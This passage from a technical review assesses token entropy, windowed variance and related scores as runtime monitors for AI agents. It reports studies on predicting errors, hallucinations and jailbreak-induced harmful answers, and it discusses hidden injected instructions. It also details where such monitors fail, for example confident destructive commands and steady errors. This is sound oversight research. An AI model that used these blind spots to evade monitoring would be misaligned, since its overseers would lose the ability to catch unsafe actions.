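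Dilution of this kind may explain some of the results in *Descriptive versus Regulatory Uncertainty in Bounded Predictive Systems* (Gamal Eldin, 2026), which tested GPT-4o-mini on 1,000 mathematics problems at each of three levels of difficulty. Accuracy fell from 95 to 82 to 62 per cent, while mean entropy hardly changed, at 0.172, 0.167 and 0.186 nats. Gamal Eldin notes that averaging over all tokens weakens any signal in the final answer, and that the calculation used only the ten most likely candidates for each token. The averages also don't show whether wrong answers had higher entropy than right ones within each level.

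Adding entropies or surprisals instead of averaging them gives longer answers larger totals. If long answers are also wrong more often, the total will appear to predict errors even if it measures nothing but length. Lin and colleagues warn that this is especially likely with agents, because their runs vary so much in length.

Token entropy counts differences in wording, which a monitor of actions needs to ignore. The monitor can instead sample the agent's next action several times without executing it and calculate the entropy of the proposed tool calls, which is 0 in the example of the four wordings. This requires a rule for deciding when two actions are equivalent, and equivalence is harder to judge for actions than for sentences. For example, moving a file to the recycle bin is similar to archiving it if the bin keeps files indefinitely, but similar to deleting it if the bin empties every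 night.

At the level of whole plans, entropies add up by the *chain rule*. For a sequence of actions $A_1, \dots, A_T$,

$$H(A_1,\dots,A_T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} H(A_t \mid A_1,\dots,A_{t-1})$$

If a plan has 30 steps and each choice of action has 0.2 nats of entropy, the total is 6 nats, equivalent to about 400 equally likely plans. Nearly all of those plans might leave the folder in the same state. The entropy at each step is an average over every way the earlier steps could have gone, but a monitor has data from only one of them.

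In a real run, replies from users and tools also add uncertainty. Oh and colleagues tested whether an agent's model could estimate this uncertainty by assigning probabilities to a simulated user's messages. Its estimates differed considerably from those of the model that wrote the messages.

### Which models provide the probabilities

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read its full next-token distribution. Providers of commercial models decide how much of the distribution customers can see, and often show none of it for the most capable models.

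According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers can request token probabilities only when the *reasoning effort* (how much intermediate reasoning a model writes) is set to "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna offer that setting, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't. The entropy of an agent that runs on one of the first three models can therefore be measured only when the agent works without reasoning.

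Even without reasoning, the token probabilities may be incomplete. In the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, developers reported that several models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 returned the probability of each generated token. Requests for two or more candidates per token caused server errors on the models after GPT-5.1, although one developer later got such a request to work on GPT-5.4. In another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a developer reported that the probabilities came back empty when the output had to follow a fixed data format. Agents often write their actions in such formats, so the probabilities may be missing where they would be most useful for monitoring.

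OpenAI's *Create chat completion* lists January 14, 2027 as the shutdown date for three of the models used in these experiments: GPT-4.1 (Oh and colleagues), GPT-4.1-mini (Pawar and colleagues) and GPT-4o-mini (Gamal Eldin).

Google has also reduced access to token probabilities. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced them for Gemini models on Google's Vertex AI service. A developer, J_Kvt, later found that Gemini 2.5 Flash returned them but Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.6 Flash did not (*Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*). A reply on Google's forum confirmed that the change was intentional and applied to all 3.x models.

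If a service returns only the probability $p$ of the generated token, a monitor can still calculate surprisal and perplexity. It can also place limits on the entropy. The remaining probability, $1-p$, may belong to one other token or be spread evenly over all of them, so

$$h(p) \le H \le h(p) + (1-p)\ln(n-1)$$

where $h(p) = -p\ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p)$. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a probability of 0.99, entropy must lie between 0.056 and 0.171. With a probability of 0.5, it could be anywhere from 0.69 to 6.45. The generated token's probability is therefore a good substitute for entropy when the model is confident and a poor one when it isn't.

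If the service returns only text, a monitor can sample several answers and calculate semantic entropy from how many share each meaning, or ask the model to state its confidence as a number. Sampling makes the proposal much less appealing, since entropy was supposed to require almost no extra computation. A small sample will also usually miss an action with a probability of 1 per cent.

### Predicting wrong answers

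Most comparisons of these measures use questions with known answers. The AUROC then shows how well a measure ranks wrong answers above right ones.

*Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) compares semantic entropy with the surprisal of the whole answer and with two probes. Semantic entropy did best on two sets of medical and biomedical questions. Both probes did better than surprisal on one set, but one probe did slightly worse than surprisal on the other.

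Token entropy did much worse in *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025), which tests signals for detecting *hallucinations*, or unsupported statements, in text from the open model Qwen2.5-7B. On four datasets, entropy had AUROCs of 0.512, 0.496, 0.472 and 0.309, lower than those of the trained probes. The first three are about what guessing would give. The last means that hallucinations usually had lower entropy than correct text. Reversing the signal would have raised that AUROC to 0.691, but an operator would need labelled examples to know to reverse it.

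The AUROC of semantic entropy also varies widely. *BEACON* (2026) reports 0.595 for semantic entropy alone and 0.825 for a detector that combines it with 30 other features. Pawar and colleagues tested 13 methods on seven sets of questions and four models, usually with ten sampled answers per question. For GPT-5.4, standard semantic entropy ranged from 0.481 to 0.624, and one of their classifiers, which combined semantic entropy with features of the token probabilities, ranged from 0.516 to 0.802.

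| Test | Token-based measure | Semantic entropy | Trained method |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, BioASQ | 0.662 (answer surprisal) | 0.760 | 0.721 and 0.723 (probes) |
| *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, MedicalQA | 0.622 (answer surprisal) | 0.702 | 0.610 and 0.659 (probes) |
| *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, four datasets | 0.309 to 0.512 (token entropy) | – | Higher (probes) |
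| *BEACON* | – | 0.595 | 0.825 (31 features) |
| Pawar and colleagues, GPT-5.4, seven datasets | – | 0.481 to 0.624 | 0.516 to 0.802 (combined classifier) |

The rows use different models and questions, so values are comparable only within a row. The table has no token-based value for GPT-5.4 because the service returned only one candidate per token, which made the entropy zero. Pawar and colleagues did calculate a token-based score for GPT-5.4, with AUROCs from 0.560 to 0.812, but it measured only how much the model's confidence varied across sampled answers.

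Semantic entropy often failed because the model repeated the same mistake. Depending on the dataset, for 39 to 99 per cent of the questions that produced hallucinations, all the sampled answers fell into one group, which makes semantic entropy zero. Token-based uncertainty was still higher for the wrong answers in most of these cases. But 21 to 56 per cent of the wrong answers in a single group, depending on the dataset, had lower token-based uncertainty than the median for correct answers. Neither measure can identify a mistake that the model makes consistently and with high token confidence, like the destructive command with a probability of 99 per cent.

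### Predicting failure in multi-step agents

An agent's run may contain thousands of tokens, most of which have little to do with whether the run succeeds. Oh and colleagues tested token entropy on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks in which an agent talks to a user and changes records. They averaged entropy over all the tokens the agent generated in a run, then measured how well the average predicted failure. For GPT-4.1, the AUROC was 0.580 on retail tasks and 0.611 on telecom tasks. For the open model Kimi-K2.5, it was 0.468 on retail and 0.664 on telecom. The last figure is the least certain because the model succeeded on 96.5 per cent of its telecom tasks, which left few failures to predict.

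In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test with five open-weight models of 27 billion to a trillion parameters. The models answered difficult research questions by searching the web and reading pages. Each model attempted every question eight times, with up to 80 tool calls per attempt. The researchers calculated several measures at every step and tried six ways of combining the step values into one score, such as the mean, the maximum or the last value.

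Across the 15 combinations of model and question set, the best version of entropy had AUROCs from 0.469 to 0.750, with a mean of 0.66. Using only the most uncertain token raised the mean to 0.70, which suggests that averaging over tokens had hidden some of the signal. Both means are slightly inflated because the researchers chose how to combine steps after seeing which method did best. The agents' stated confidence at the last step was a much better predictor, with a mean AUROC of 0.85.

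For two of the models, Li and colleagues also calculated semantic entropy by counting the different answers from the eight runs. Its AUROC ranged from 0.783 to 0.844, compared with 0.692 to 0.748 for token entropy. However, it requires eight finished runs, so an agent that runs only once can't use it as a warning partway through.

None of the other signals gave much warning either. Halfway through a run, no measure had an average AUROC above 0.60, and 90 per cent of the way through, all were still below 0.70. Li and colleagues attribute this partly to agents abandoning one line of search for another, which makes uncertainty about the abandoned search a poor guide to the final answer. This happened in 87 per cent of runs on one question set.

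The pattern was different for command-line tasks, where actions have lasting effects and agents changed direction less often. On these tasks, stated confidence at the halfway point had AUROCs from 0.655 to 0.781 in three models. This is encouraging for agents that edit or delete files, but Li and colleagues reported no token entropy for these tasks. On the research questions, restarting a run after low final confidence worked better than interrupting it when confidence fell. The folder-tidying agent couldn't rely on restarting, because that wouldn't bring back a deleted file.

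Other researchers have tried to account for what token probabilities miss. *UProp* (2025) models how uncertainty passes from earlier decisions to later ones. *TRACER* (2026) notes that token confidence can stay high while an agent repeats itself or misuses a tool. At each step, its risk score takes the largest of four weighted signals: surprisal, repetition, a mismatch between the agent's action and the tool's response, and poor coordination with the user. Taking the largest value prevents low surprisal from cancelling out evidence that the agent is stuck.

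Whether failure goes with high or low entropy can depend on the *harness*, the program that assembles the model's context and runs its tools. *AlphaDiana* (2026) compares runs of one open model, Gemma-4-31B, on the same visual questions with different harnesses. Many failures were long, low-entropy runs when the model used a harness called OpenCode or answered directly. With the ZeroClaw harness, failed runs had higher entropy than successful ones. An operator who changed only the harness might therefore have to set an entropy alarm to trigger on high values instead of low ones, or vice versa.

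## Variance of entropy over a recent window

If failures coincide with high entropy in one harness and low entropy in another, a monitor might work better by tracking changes in entropy than by checking for a particular level. Windowed variance rises when entropy swings in either direction and stays low when entropy is steady.

### The definition and four small windows

For the last $w$ entropy values, with mean $m_t$, windowed variance is

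$$V_t=\frac{1}{w}\sum_{i=t-w+1}^{t}(H_i-m_t)^2$$

The values can belong to single tokens or, as in the folder example, to whole steps. (Varentropy describes a single distribution and needs no window.) A monitor doesn't have to repeat the whole sum each time. It keeps a running sum $S$ of the values and a running sum $Q$ of their squares, adds the newest value and subtracts the one that leaves the window:

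$$S_t=S_{t-1}+H_t-H_{t-w},\qquad Q_t=Q_{t-1}+H_t^2-H_{t-w}^2,\qquad V_t=\frac{Q_t}{w}-\left(\frac{S_t}{w}\right)^2$$

Four windows of four values show what the number captures:

| Entropy values (nats) | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| 0.2, 1.8, 0.2, 1.8 | 1.0 | 0.64 |
| 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.20 |
| 1.6, 1.2, 0.8, 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.20 |

The constant window is the most uncertain of the four, with an entropy of 2.0 nats at every position, equivalent to about seven equally likely tokens, yet its variance is 0. The rising and falling windows have the same variance, although the output becomes less certain in one and more certain in the other. Variance also does not depend on order, so 0.2, 0.2, 1.8, 1.8 has a variance of 0.64, the same as the alternating window.

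These blind spots would affect the folder-tidying agent. Its entropy jumped from about 0.2 to 1.4 when it reached the ambiguous file, and the five-step variance rose to 0.21. If the next four steps were just as doubtful, each with an entropy of 1.4, the variance would go to 0.33, 0.32, 0.23 and then 0. By the fifth doubtful step, a controller that used only variance would have restored the ordinary safety weight, even though the agent was still just as undecided. When the agent resolved its doubt and entropy dropped back to 0.2, the variance would jump again and trigger a false alarm.

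The direction of change in entropy seems to matter in practice. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) tracked entropy from step to step in chains of mathematical reasoning. The odds of a correct answer were 2.5 times as high when entropy fell at every step, but the size of the total fall did not predict correctness. A preregistered reproduction, *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026), found that the number of interruptions to the fall predicted correctness but their size added little. This is a problem for variance, which squares each deviation and so gives the largest swings the most weight. The reproduction also found that the entropy of the last step ranked chains better than whether entropy had fallen at every step.

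*ERR+* (2026) compared correct and incorrect attempts at competition mathematics. In correct attempts, average entropy dropped sharply after an exploratory phase and stayed down, while in incorrect ones it tended to stay high. A window that spans such a drop has high variance just as the model settles on a good solution.

### Why growing fluctuations might be a warning

The theoretical case for using variance comes from the study of *tipping points*, where a small change in conditions moves a system into a very different state. *Mathematical Modeling of Common-Pool Resources* (2026) compares the system to a ball in a well. Random knocks push the ball up the sides, and it rolls back. As a tipping point approaches, the well flattens and the ball takes longer to return, which researchers call *critical slowing down*. The effects of successive knocks therefore accumulate.

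Near the bottom of the well, the ball's displacement $x$ approximately follows

$$dx=\lambda x\,dt+\sigma\,dW$$

where $\lambda$ is negative and its size is the speed of recovery, $\sigma$ is the strength of the knocks and $dW$ is random noise. *Prospects for acoustically monitoring ecosystem tipping points* (2025) gives the two standard consequences:

$$\mathrm{Var}(x)=-\frac{\sigma^2}{2\lambda},\qquad \rho(\tau)=e^{\lambda\tau}$$

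Here $\rho(\tau)$ is the *autocorrelation*, the correlation between values a time $\tau$ apart. With $\sigma=1$, when the recovery speed falls from 1 to 0.1, the variance rises from 0.5 to 5 and the autocorrelation at $\tau=1$ rises from 0.37 to 0.90.

Stephen Carpenter and William Brock tested the idea in *Rising variance* (2006) on a simulated lake, where fluctuations in phosphorus grew about a decade before the lake shifted to a state overloaded with nutrients. Researchers still use variance to forecast such shifts, as in *Detecting and forecasting tipping points from sample variance alone* (2026).

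The theory applies only when conditions change slowly and the stable state is disappearing. *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades* (2025) separates this case from tipping caused by a large random shock and tipping caused by conditions changing too fast for the system to keep up. A large enough shock can push a system out of a state that hasn't become less stable, without any growth in fluctuations beforehand. Even gradual tipping can happen without warning. The paper reports cases in which one system drives another and only the driving system shows warning signs.

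False alarms are also well known. According to the review *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026), variance and autocorrelation can both rise in a purely linear system, which has no tipping point, if the noise is correlated and its properties change over time. The review adds that the measured quantity must strongly reflect the part of the system that is losing stability. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) gives an example with two linked variables, position and velocity. As the tipping point approaches, the autocorrelation of position rises, while that of velocity settles at a value that shows no slowing.

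### Does text generation meet the conditions?

Text generation has some of the ingredients. The model's output feeds back into its input, and random sampling supplies the knocks.

The other conditions look doubtful. Entropy has no single resting value, because its normal level depends on what the model is writing. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) found that it can also drift downwards by itself at low sampling temperatures. The noise isn't constant either, since sampling adds almost no randomness when one token has nearly all the probability and a lot when many tokens share it. The noise therefore changes with entropy itself, which can cause the false alarm that occurs in linear systems.

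An agent's circumstances also tend to change abruptly. A search result or a document with a hidden instruction can add thousands of tokens to the context between steps, which resembles a sudden shock more than a gradual loss of stability. Entropy may also not reflect what is losing stability, since an agent can switch from confidently asking to confidently deleting without any change in entropy.

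An experimenter could test directly for critical slowing down by inserting a harmless disturbance, such as an irrelevant sentence, at various points in many runs and counting how many tokens pass before the model's predictions match those of an undisturbed copy. If recovery took longer as a failure approached, critical slowing down would be more than an analogy. The entropy experiments described below measure fluctuations but not recovery, so they can show that fluctuations predict errors, but not that a tipping point is the reason.

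### Fluctuations in ordinary text

Entropy varies from token to token even when nothing is wrong. After "San Fran", the token that completes "San Francisco" is nearly certain, but many tokens could start a new sentence. *The Stable Entropy Hypothesis and Entropy-Aware Decoding* (Arora, O'Donnell and colleagues, 2023) attributes this variance to punctuation, abbreviations, function words, multi-token words and words that often occur together.

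Entropy is especially uneven across the tokens that reasoning models generate. In *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring* (2026), the 60 per cent of tokens with the lowest entropy contributed almost nothing to total entropy, and a small number of transition words contributed most of the rest. *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) found that words such as "maybe" and "perhaps" were common among the 5 per cent of tokens with the highest entropy.

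Suppose, as a simplified case, that each token independently has a 20 per cent chance of an entropy of 1.5 and otherwise has an entropy of 0. In about 11 per cent of ten-token windows, every token has an entropy of 0, so the variance is 0. In about 3 per cent, at least five tokens have an entropy of 1.5, and the variance is usually 0.56. A monitor using such short windows would therefore record variances from 0 to about 0.56 even though the model's behaviour never changed.

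The variance and mean of entropy are likely to give similar information often. If a share $q$ of the tokens in the window has entropy $h$ and the rest have none, the mean is $qh$ and the variance is $q(1-q)h^2$. While $q$ is small, the variance is roughly $h$ times the mean, so the two rise and fall together. They diverge only when uncertain tokens become common, and once $q$ exceeds one half, the variance falls as the mean continues to rise.

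Arora and colleagues treated the fluctuations as noise and smoothed them by replacing each entropy with the average of the last few. They then calculated the mean of the smoothed entropy at each position across many human-written texts. They called the region within 1.5 standard deviations of that mean the *stable entropy zone*, which contained about 87 per cent of the smoothed values. For GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model, on Wikipedia articles, the mean was almost flat at about 2.9 nats and the zone was about 2 nats wide.

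The researchers then generated text with many different sampling settings. Settings that left the zone more often produced text that scored worse on an automatic quality measure (correlation −0.92). Falling below the zone correlated with repetition (0.96), and rising above it correlated negatively with similarity to the true continuation (−0.93). These correlations compare sampling settings rather than individual texts, so they don't show how well a monitor could identify a single bad text.

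This older work supports an alarm with upper and lower entropy limits more than one based on variance. When GPT-2 XL always chose the most likely token, its text became repetitive and its smoothed entropy collapsed. Once entropy has stayed near zero for a whole window, its variance is near zero too. The zone's values are also dated. Gamal Eldin's averages for GPT-4o-mini on mathematics problems were under 0.2 nats, far below the zone for GPT-2 XL on Wikipedia.

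### Switches between reasoning and action

Agents alternate between free prose and commands with a fixed syntax, which adds a regular source of variance. Grotov and Malykh (2026), in *How to Speculate about Uncertainty in Agentic Coding?*, measured this in software agents. Since many commercial models don't provide their probabilities, they ran the agent's text through a small open model, Qwen3-4B, and calculated the entropy of that model's predictions. Entropy was high during reasoning and fell sharply when the agent began to write a tool call.

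Entropy was higher than usual during the reasoning before a failed action but lower than usual in the tool call itself, so averaging over both phases cancels part of the signal. When Grotov and Malykh calculated their features separately for each phase, the AUROC for predicting execution errors on one set of programming tasks rose from 0.71 to 0.76.

Variance across the switch from reasoning to action might distinguish successful steps from failing ones when the mean doesn't. Suppose successful steps have an entropy of 0.8 in reasoning and 0.2 in action, and failing steps have 0.9 and 0.1. If the phases are equally long, the mean is 0.5 in both cases, but the variance is 0.09 for success and 0.16 for failure. Grotov and Malykh didn't test this, because they used variance only within each phase, as one of eight statistics for each signal over the last three steps. Variance across the switch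 would also depend on the relative lengths of the phases. If reasoning took up 90 per cent of the window, the failing step's variance would drop to about 0.06, below the 0.09 of a successful step with equal phases.

### The Entropy Dynamics Instability Score

Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *EDIS*, combined variance with counts of two kinds of sudden rise. Their Entropy Dynamics Instability Score (EDIS) works in three stages:

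1. **Count burst spikes.** For each position $t$, compare the entropy with its value $w$ tokens later. A rise of more than 1.36 nats counts as a burst.
2. **Count rebounds.** At each token, subtract the lowest entropy so far from the current entropy. A difference of more than 1.33 nats counts as a rebound.
3. **Combine.** Average the two counts and multiply the result by one plus the variance of entropy over the whole response:

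$$\mathrm{EDIS}=\frac{S_{\text{burst}}+S_{\text{rebound}}}{2}\,\bigl(1+\mathrm{Var}(H)\bigr)$$

In an example with a window of two, six tokens have entropies of 0.1, 0.9, 1.6, 0.2, 1.7 and 0.1. The rise from 0.1 to 1.6 is a burst, and the values 1.6 and 1.7 are both rebounds from the low of 0.1. One burst and two rebounds give an average count of 1.5. The variance of the six entropies is 0.47, so the score is 1.5 × (1 + 0.47), or about 2.2.

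Zhu and colleagues describe a burst as a steady loss of confidence, but the formula compares only the two ends of the window, so one isolated spike can count as a burst. The rebound count uses a minimum that never resets, and in most text some token soon has an entropy close to 0. From then on, any token with an entropy above about 1.33 nats counts as a rebound. The score doesn't divide either count by the length of the response, so a longer answer with the same share of uncertain tokens scores higher.

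The main test used 26,356 answers by Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model, to problems from four collections. EDIS ranked wrong answers above right ones with an AUROC of 0.804, compared with 0.673 for mean entropy. Among the tenth of answers with the lowest EDIS, 91.1 per cent were correct, compared with 61.0 per cent among the tenth with the lowest mean entropy.

The score also helped to choose among several answers to the same problem. The small model's average accuracy rose from 29.9 per cent with eight unselected attempts to 54.5 per cent with the eight steadiest of 128. The same procedure added only 3.4 percentage points for Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which was already at 58.8 per cent. The advantage of EDIS over mean entropy varied with the sampling temperature. With 16 attempts and a vote weighted by confidence, EDIS led by 50.7 to 41.9 per cent at a temperature of 0.2, by 67.8 to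 49.6 per cent at 0.6, and by 63.3 to 61.1 per cent at 1.0.

It is hard to tell how much of this is due to variance, because the paper doesn't report results for variance alone, for maximum entropy or for answer length. In one worked pair of answers, the wrong answer had an average spike count of 51.5 and an EDIS of 110.8, whereas the right one had 7.0 and 7.9. These figures imply variances of about 1.15 and 0.13. For this pair, the spike count therefore contributed a factor of about 7.4 to the gap in EDIS and the variance term a factor of only 1.9, although the variance itself also differed strongly.

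Length could explain part of the result. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) found that incorrect attempts became much longer after the first error, which would give them more chances to accumulate spikes. It also found that entropy jumped locally at the first error and was more widely dispersed in the faulty segments, so length probably isn't the whole explanation. Dividing the spike counts by the number of tokens would be an easy check.

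### Entropy combined with change between distributions

Entropy can stay the same while the likely tokens change completely. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *I May Not Have Articulated Myself Clearly*, therefore added a measure of change between successive distributions. At each token, their instability signal is

$$I_t=\mathrm{JSD}(p_t,p_{t-1})+H_t$$

The *Jensen–Shannon divergence* (JSD) compares each distribution with the average of the two. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and reaches its maximum of $\ln 2$, about 0.693, if they have no tokens in common. The score for a whole answer is its highest value of $I_t$.

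On 300 grade-school mathematics problems answered by Llama-3.2-1B, adding the new term to maximum entropy raised the AUROC only from 0.650 to 0.657. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the combined score was 0.553 to 0.756, which is too wide to establish a difference between the two. The largest change in entropy from one token to the next had a lower AUROC of 0.563, and the largest JSD had 0.511, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

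JSD may have given a weak result because almost every answer has a step where it is close to its maximum. In ordinary prose, the candidates for one position are rarely the candidates for the next, since a noun may follow "the" and a verb may follow the noun. Including JSD therefore adds nearly the same constant to every answer's score. This hardly changes the ranking, so the combined score behaves much like maximum entropy.

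| Signal | Zhu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Chen and colleagues, Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| EDIS | 0.804 | – |
| Mean entropy | 0.673 | – |
| Peak of entropy plus JSD | – | 0.657 |
| Maximum entropy | – | 0.650 |
| Largest change in entropy | – | 0.563 |
| Largest JSD | – | 0.511 |
| Windowed variance | Not tested | Not tested |

The columns come from different problems and models, so their values aren't directly comparable. The gap in the last row matters most for the proposal. *BEACON* includes the variance of token entropy among its 31 features but doesn't report a separate score for it. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) uses mean and maximum entropy instead, and reports the best results among methods that need only one pass and the model's output probabilities.

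Chen and colleagues also tested the combined score on larger sets of questions with six models of up to eight billion parameters. The AUROC was 0.643 to 0.714 on the mathematics problems and 0.568 to 0.675 on questions that required combining facts from several passages. On a logic test, it fell to 0.054, which means the score ranked answers in almost exactly the wrong order. The model got only about 8 of those 300 questions right, so the exact figure means little, but most of its errors were steady and confident.

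The timing of the peak also mattered. In 100 further answers, accuracy was 46 per cent when instability peaked in the first quarter and 14 per cent when it peaked in the second half, though only 14 answers were in the late group. A late peak might leave no time for correction, so the researchers repeated the comparison within the first 50 tokens, and earlier peaks again went with higher accuracy. Early instability may be part of working out a problem, but a variance threshold that stays constant throughout a run would penalise it as heavily as instability just before the answer.

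Variance looks more promising when sudden rises interrupt stretches of low entropy. *Entropogram-Guided Visual Realignment Decoding* (Deng, Fu and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,228 answers to questions about images by the model Qwen3-VL-8B. Where a hallucination began, entropy rose by an average of 0.245 nats from one token to the next, compared with 0.012 at random points in correct answers. Answers with hallucinations also had longer runs of low entropy, 21.4 tokens against 17.6. In a separate sample, correct answers had higher average entropy than answers with hallucinations. An alarm for high average entropy would therefore have tended to flag correct answers, while an alarm for sudden change might have worked. But entropy changed much less before a hallucination than at its start, so such an alarm would mostly detect errors that had already begun.

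### Difficult problems and failing runs

A signal can predict errors without showing that a particular run is going wrong. Hard problems tend to produce both uncertainty and mistakes, so a monitor may only be recognising difficulty. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, separates the two effects. If $s$ is the share of right–wrong pairs of attempts that concern the same problem, then

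$$\text{AUROC}=s\cdot\text{AUROC}_{\text{within}}+(1-s)\cdot\text{AUROC}_{\text{between}}$$

With one attempt per problem, $s$ is 0, and we can't tell from the score whether the signal carries any information about the attempt itself. Problem difficulty alone can produce a high AUROC. Bulut reached 0.873 on 192,315 answers by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 by predicting success only from whether other attempts at the same problem had succeeded.

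Bulut also tested directly whether early fluctuations help predict success, using 15 summaries of the first 512 tokens. These included means and standard deviations of signals such as entropy, surprisal and changes between distributions. Features of the question alone predicted success with an AUROC of 0.83 on held-out problems. Adding the summaries raised this to 0.85, but the confidence interval for the improvement ran from −0.054 to 0.167. Windows from 128 to 2,048 tokens showed no detectable gain either. The test covered only 17 problems and two small models, so it does not rule out a moderate effect.

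This objection applies to Chen and colleagues' results because each model usually answered each question once. It applies much less to Zhu and colleagues' selection experiment, which compared attempts at the same problem, so difficulty was constant. Choosing the steadier attempts still improved accuracy.

Continuous monitoring is worthwhile for a controller only if the windowed variance identifies when a run starts to go wrong. If fluctuations in entropy indicate only that a task is hard, an operator could assess the task once and set the safety weight before the run begins.

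### Choosing the window

A short window responds quickly to changes but gives a noisy estimate of the variance. For independent, normally distributed values, the relative standard error of a variance estimated from $w$ values is about $\sqrt{2/(w-1)}$, which is 71 per cent for five values and 20 per cent for 50. Token entropies include many zeros and occasional peaks, which can make the estimate even noisier.

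A long window is slower. After $k$ tokens of a lasting jump of size $d$ from a steady level, the variance is

$$d^2\,\frac{k}{w}\left(1-\frac{k}{w}\right)$$

When entropy jumps from 0.2 to 1.4 nats and the alarm threshold for variance is 0.1, a five-token window raises the alarm at the first token at the higher level, and a 50-token window raises it at the fourth. The three-token delay can matter because a command to delete a file may be only a few tokens long.

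Correlation between neighbouring values makes the choice harder. Nearby tokens often belong to the same phrase or mistake. In *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026), knowing whether one token was hallucinated removed 76 per cent of the uncertainty about whether the next one was. That figure is for labels rather than entropies, but if entropies cluster similarly, 50 neighbouring values would carry far less information than 50 independent ones.

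Correlation can also hide the warning that the theory predicts. Suppose each value equals the previous one times a correlation $\rho$, plus fresh noise with a variance of 1. Slower recovery means a higher $\rho$. The average variance that a monitor would measure is:

| Correlation $\rho$ | Full variance | Five-value window | 50-value window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.74 | 1.26 |
| 0.9 | 5.26 | 0.78 | 3.64 |

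The full variance roughly quadruples as recovery slows, but the variance over a five-value window rises by only about 6 per cent, because slowly changing values stay close together even when they are far from normal. A monitor therefore needs a long window to detect critical slowing down, but a short one to act before a short command.

Experiments with average entropy over a window show a similar trade-off. *ARES* (2025) found that windows located important points in a model's reasoning better than single tokens did, because punctuation and function words caused many isolated peaks, but windows of 16 to 32 tokens diluted the signal. For robots, *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) reports that longer windows made predictions more accurate but usually later, and that the best length varied a lot between methods. Zhu and colleagues likewise say that their window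 and thresholds need to be adjusted for each new model.

The position of the window matters too. *How Language Models Fail* (2026) uses the mean and maximum of several signals near the start of an answer, on the theory that uncertainty is mostly noise after the model commits to a line of reasoning. An agent makes a new commitment with each action, so its monitor might need to restart the window at every step and use separate windows for reasoning and commands.

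Other rules avoid some of the weaknesses of variance. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) looks for "meltdowns", in which an agent stops making coherent progress. It calculates the entropy of the agent's tool choices over a five-step window and flags a meltdown only if the entropy is high and has risen since the previous window. Requiring a rise distinguishes a sudden loss of order from long but legitimate exploration, and it prevents a fall in entropy from triggering an alarm. However, the rule would miss an agent that repeats the same search indefinitely, which the paper counts as a meltdown, because the agent's tool entropy would be zero.

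## Entropy as a sign of unsafe behaviour and attacks

Most of the experiments so far compared entropy with wrong answers or failed tasks, which are different from unsafe behaviour. An agent that follows a hidden instruction to email invoices to a stranger may carry out every step correctly, and a model that refuses a harmful request hasn't given an answer that can be marked right or wrong. A signal could therefore predict mistakes well and still be useless for detecting harm, or the reverse.

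### Refusals and harmful answers

The most direct evidence comes from *Safety Instincts*, which tested four models on 1,000 jailbreak attempts and averaged output entropy over all the tokens of each answer. In every model, harmful answers had higher average entropy than safe answers, which were mostly refusals.

| Model | Mean entropy, safe | Mean entropy, harmful | Gap | Cohen's *d* | Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic |
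|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.477 | 1.161 | 0.684 | 1.015 | 0.569 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.668 | 1.158 | 0.490 | 0.580 | 0.303 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.911 | 1.413 | 0.502 | 0.938 | 0.528 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.651 | 1.016 | 0.365 | 0.828 | 0.476 |

*Cohen's d* is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread within each group, and researchers usually call 0.8 or more large. If the entropies were normally distributed with equal spread, these values would correspond to AUROCs from 0.66 to 0.76, close to the better results for predicting wrong answers. The *Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic* is the largest gap, at any single threshold, between the shares of harmful and safe answers above it. For Llama-3.1-8B, the share of harmful answers is 57 percentage points higher at the best threshold, so an alarm set there might, for example, catch 80 per cent of harmful answers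 and flag 23 per cent of safe ones.

The researchers also sorted tokens by function. Entropy was lowest for words that express refusal or name a risk, such as "I cannot" and "illegal", and highest for words that signal willingness, such as "Sure" and "steps". They conclude that models "know" when they should refuse.

### Safety or fixed wording

The researchers' own theory allows a simpler explanation of low entropy, which is that the model is reciting a familiar sentence. During safety training, a model practises refusing in a small number of ways, so its probability concentrates on a few templates. The researchers also identified refusals partly by matching a list of stock openings such as "I'm sorry", so the wording may have affected which answers counted as safe.

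Refusals can be formulaic. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) found that 72 per cent of 144 refusals in which GPT-4o gave no reason were identical. Newer models refuse in more varied language and with more explanation, which could shrink the entropy gap even if they refuse just as reliably.

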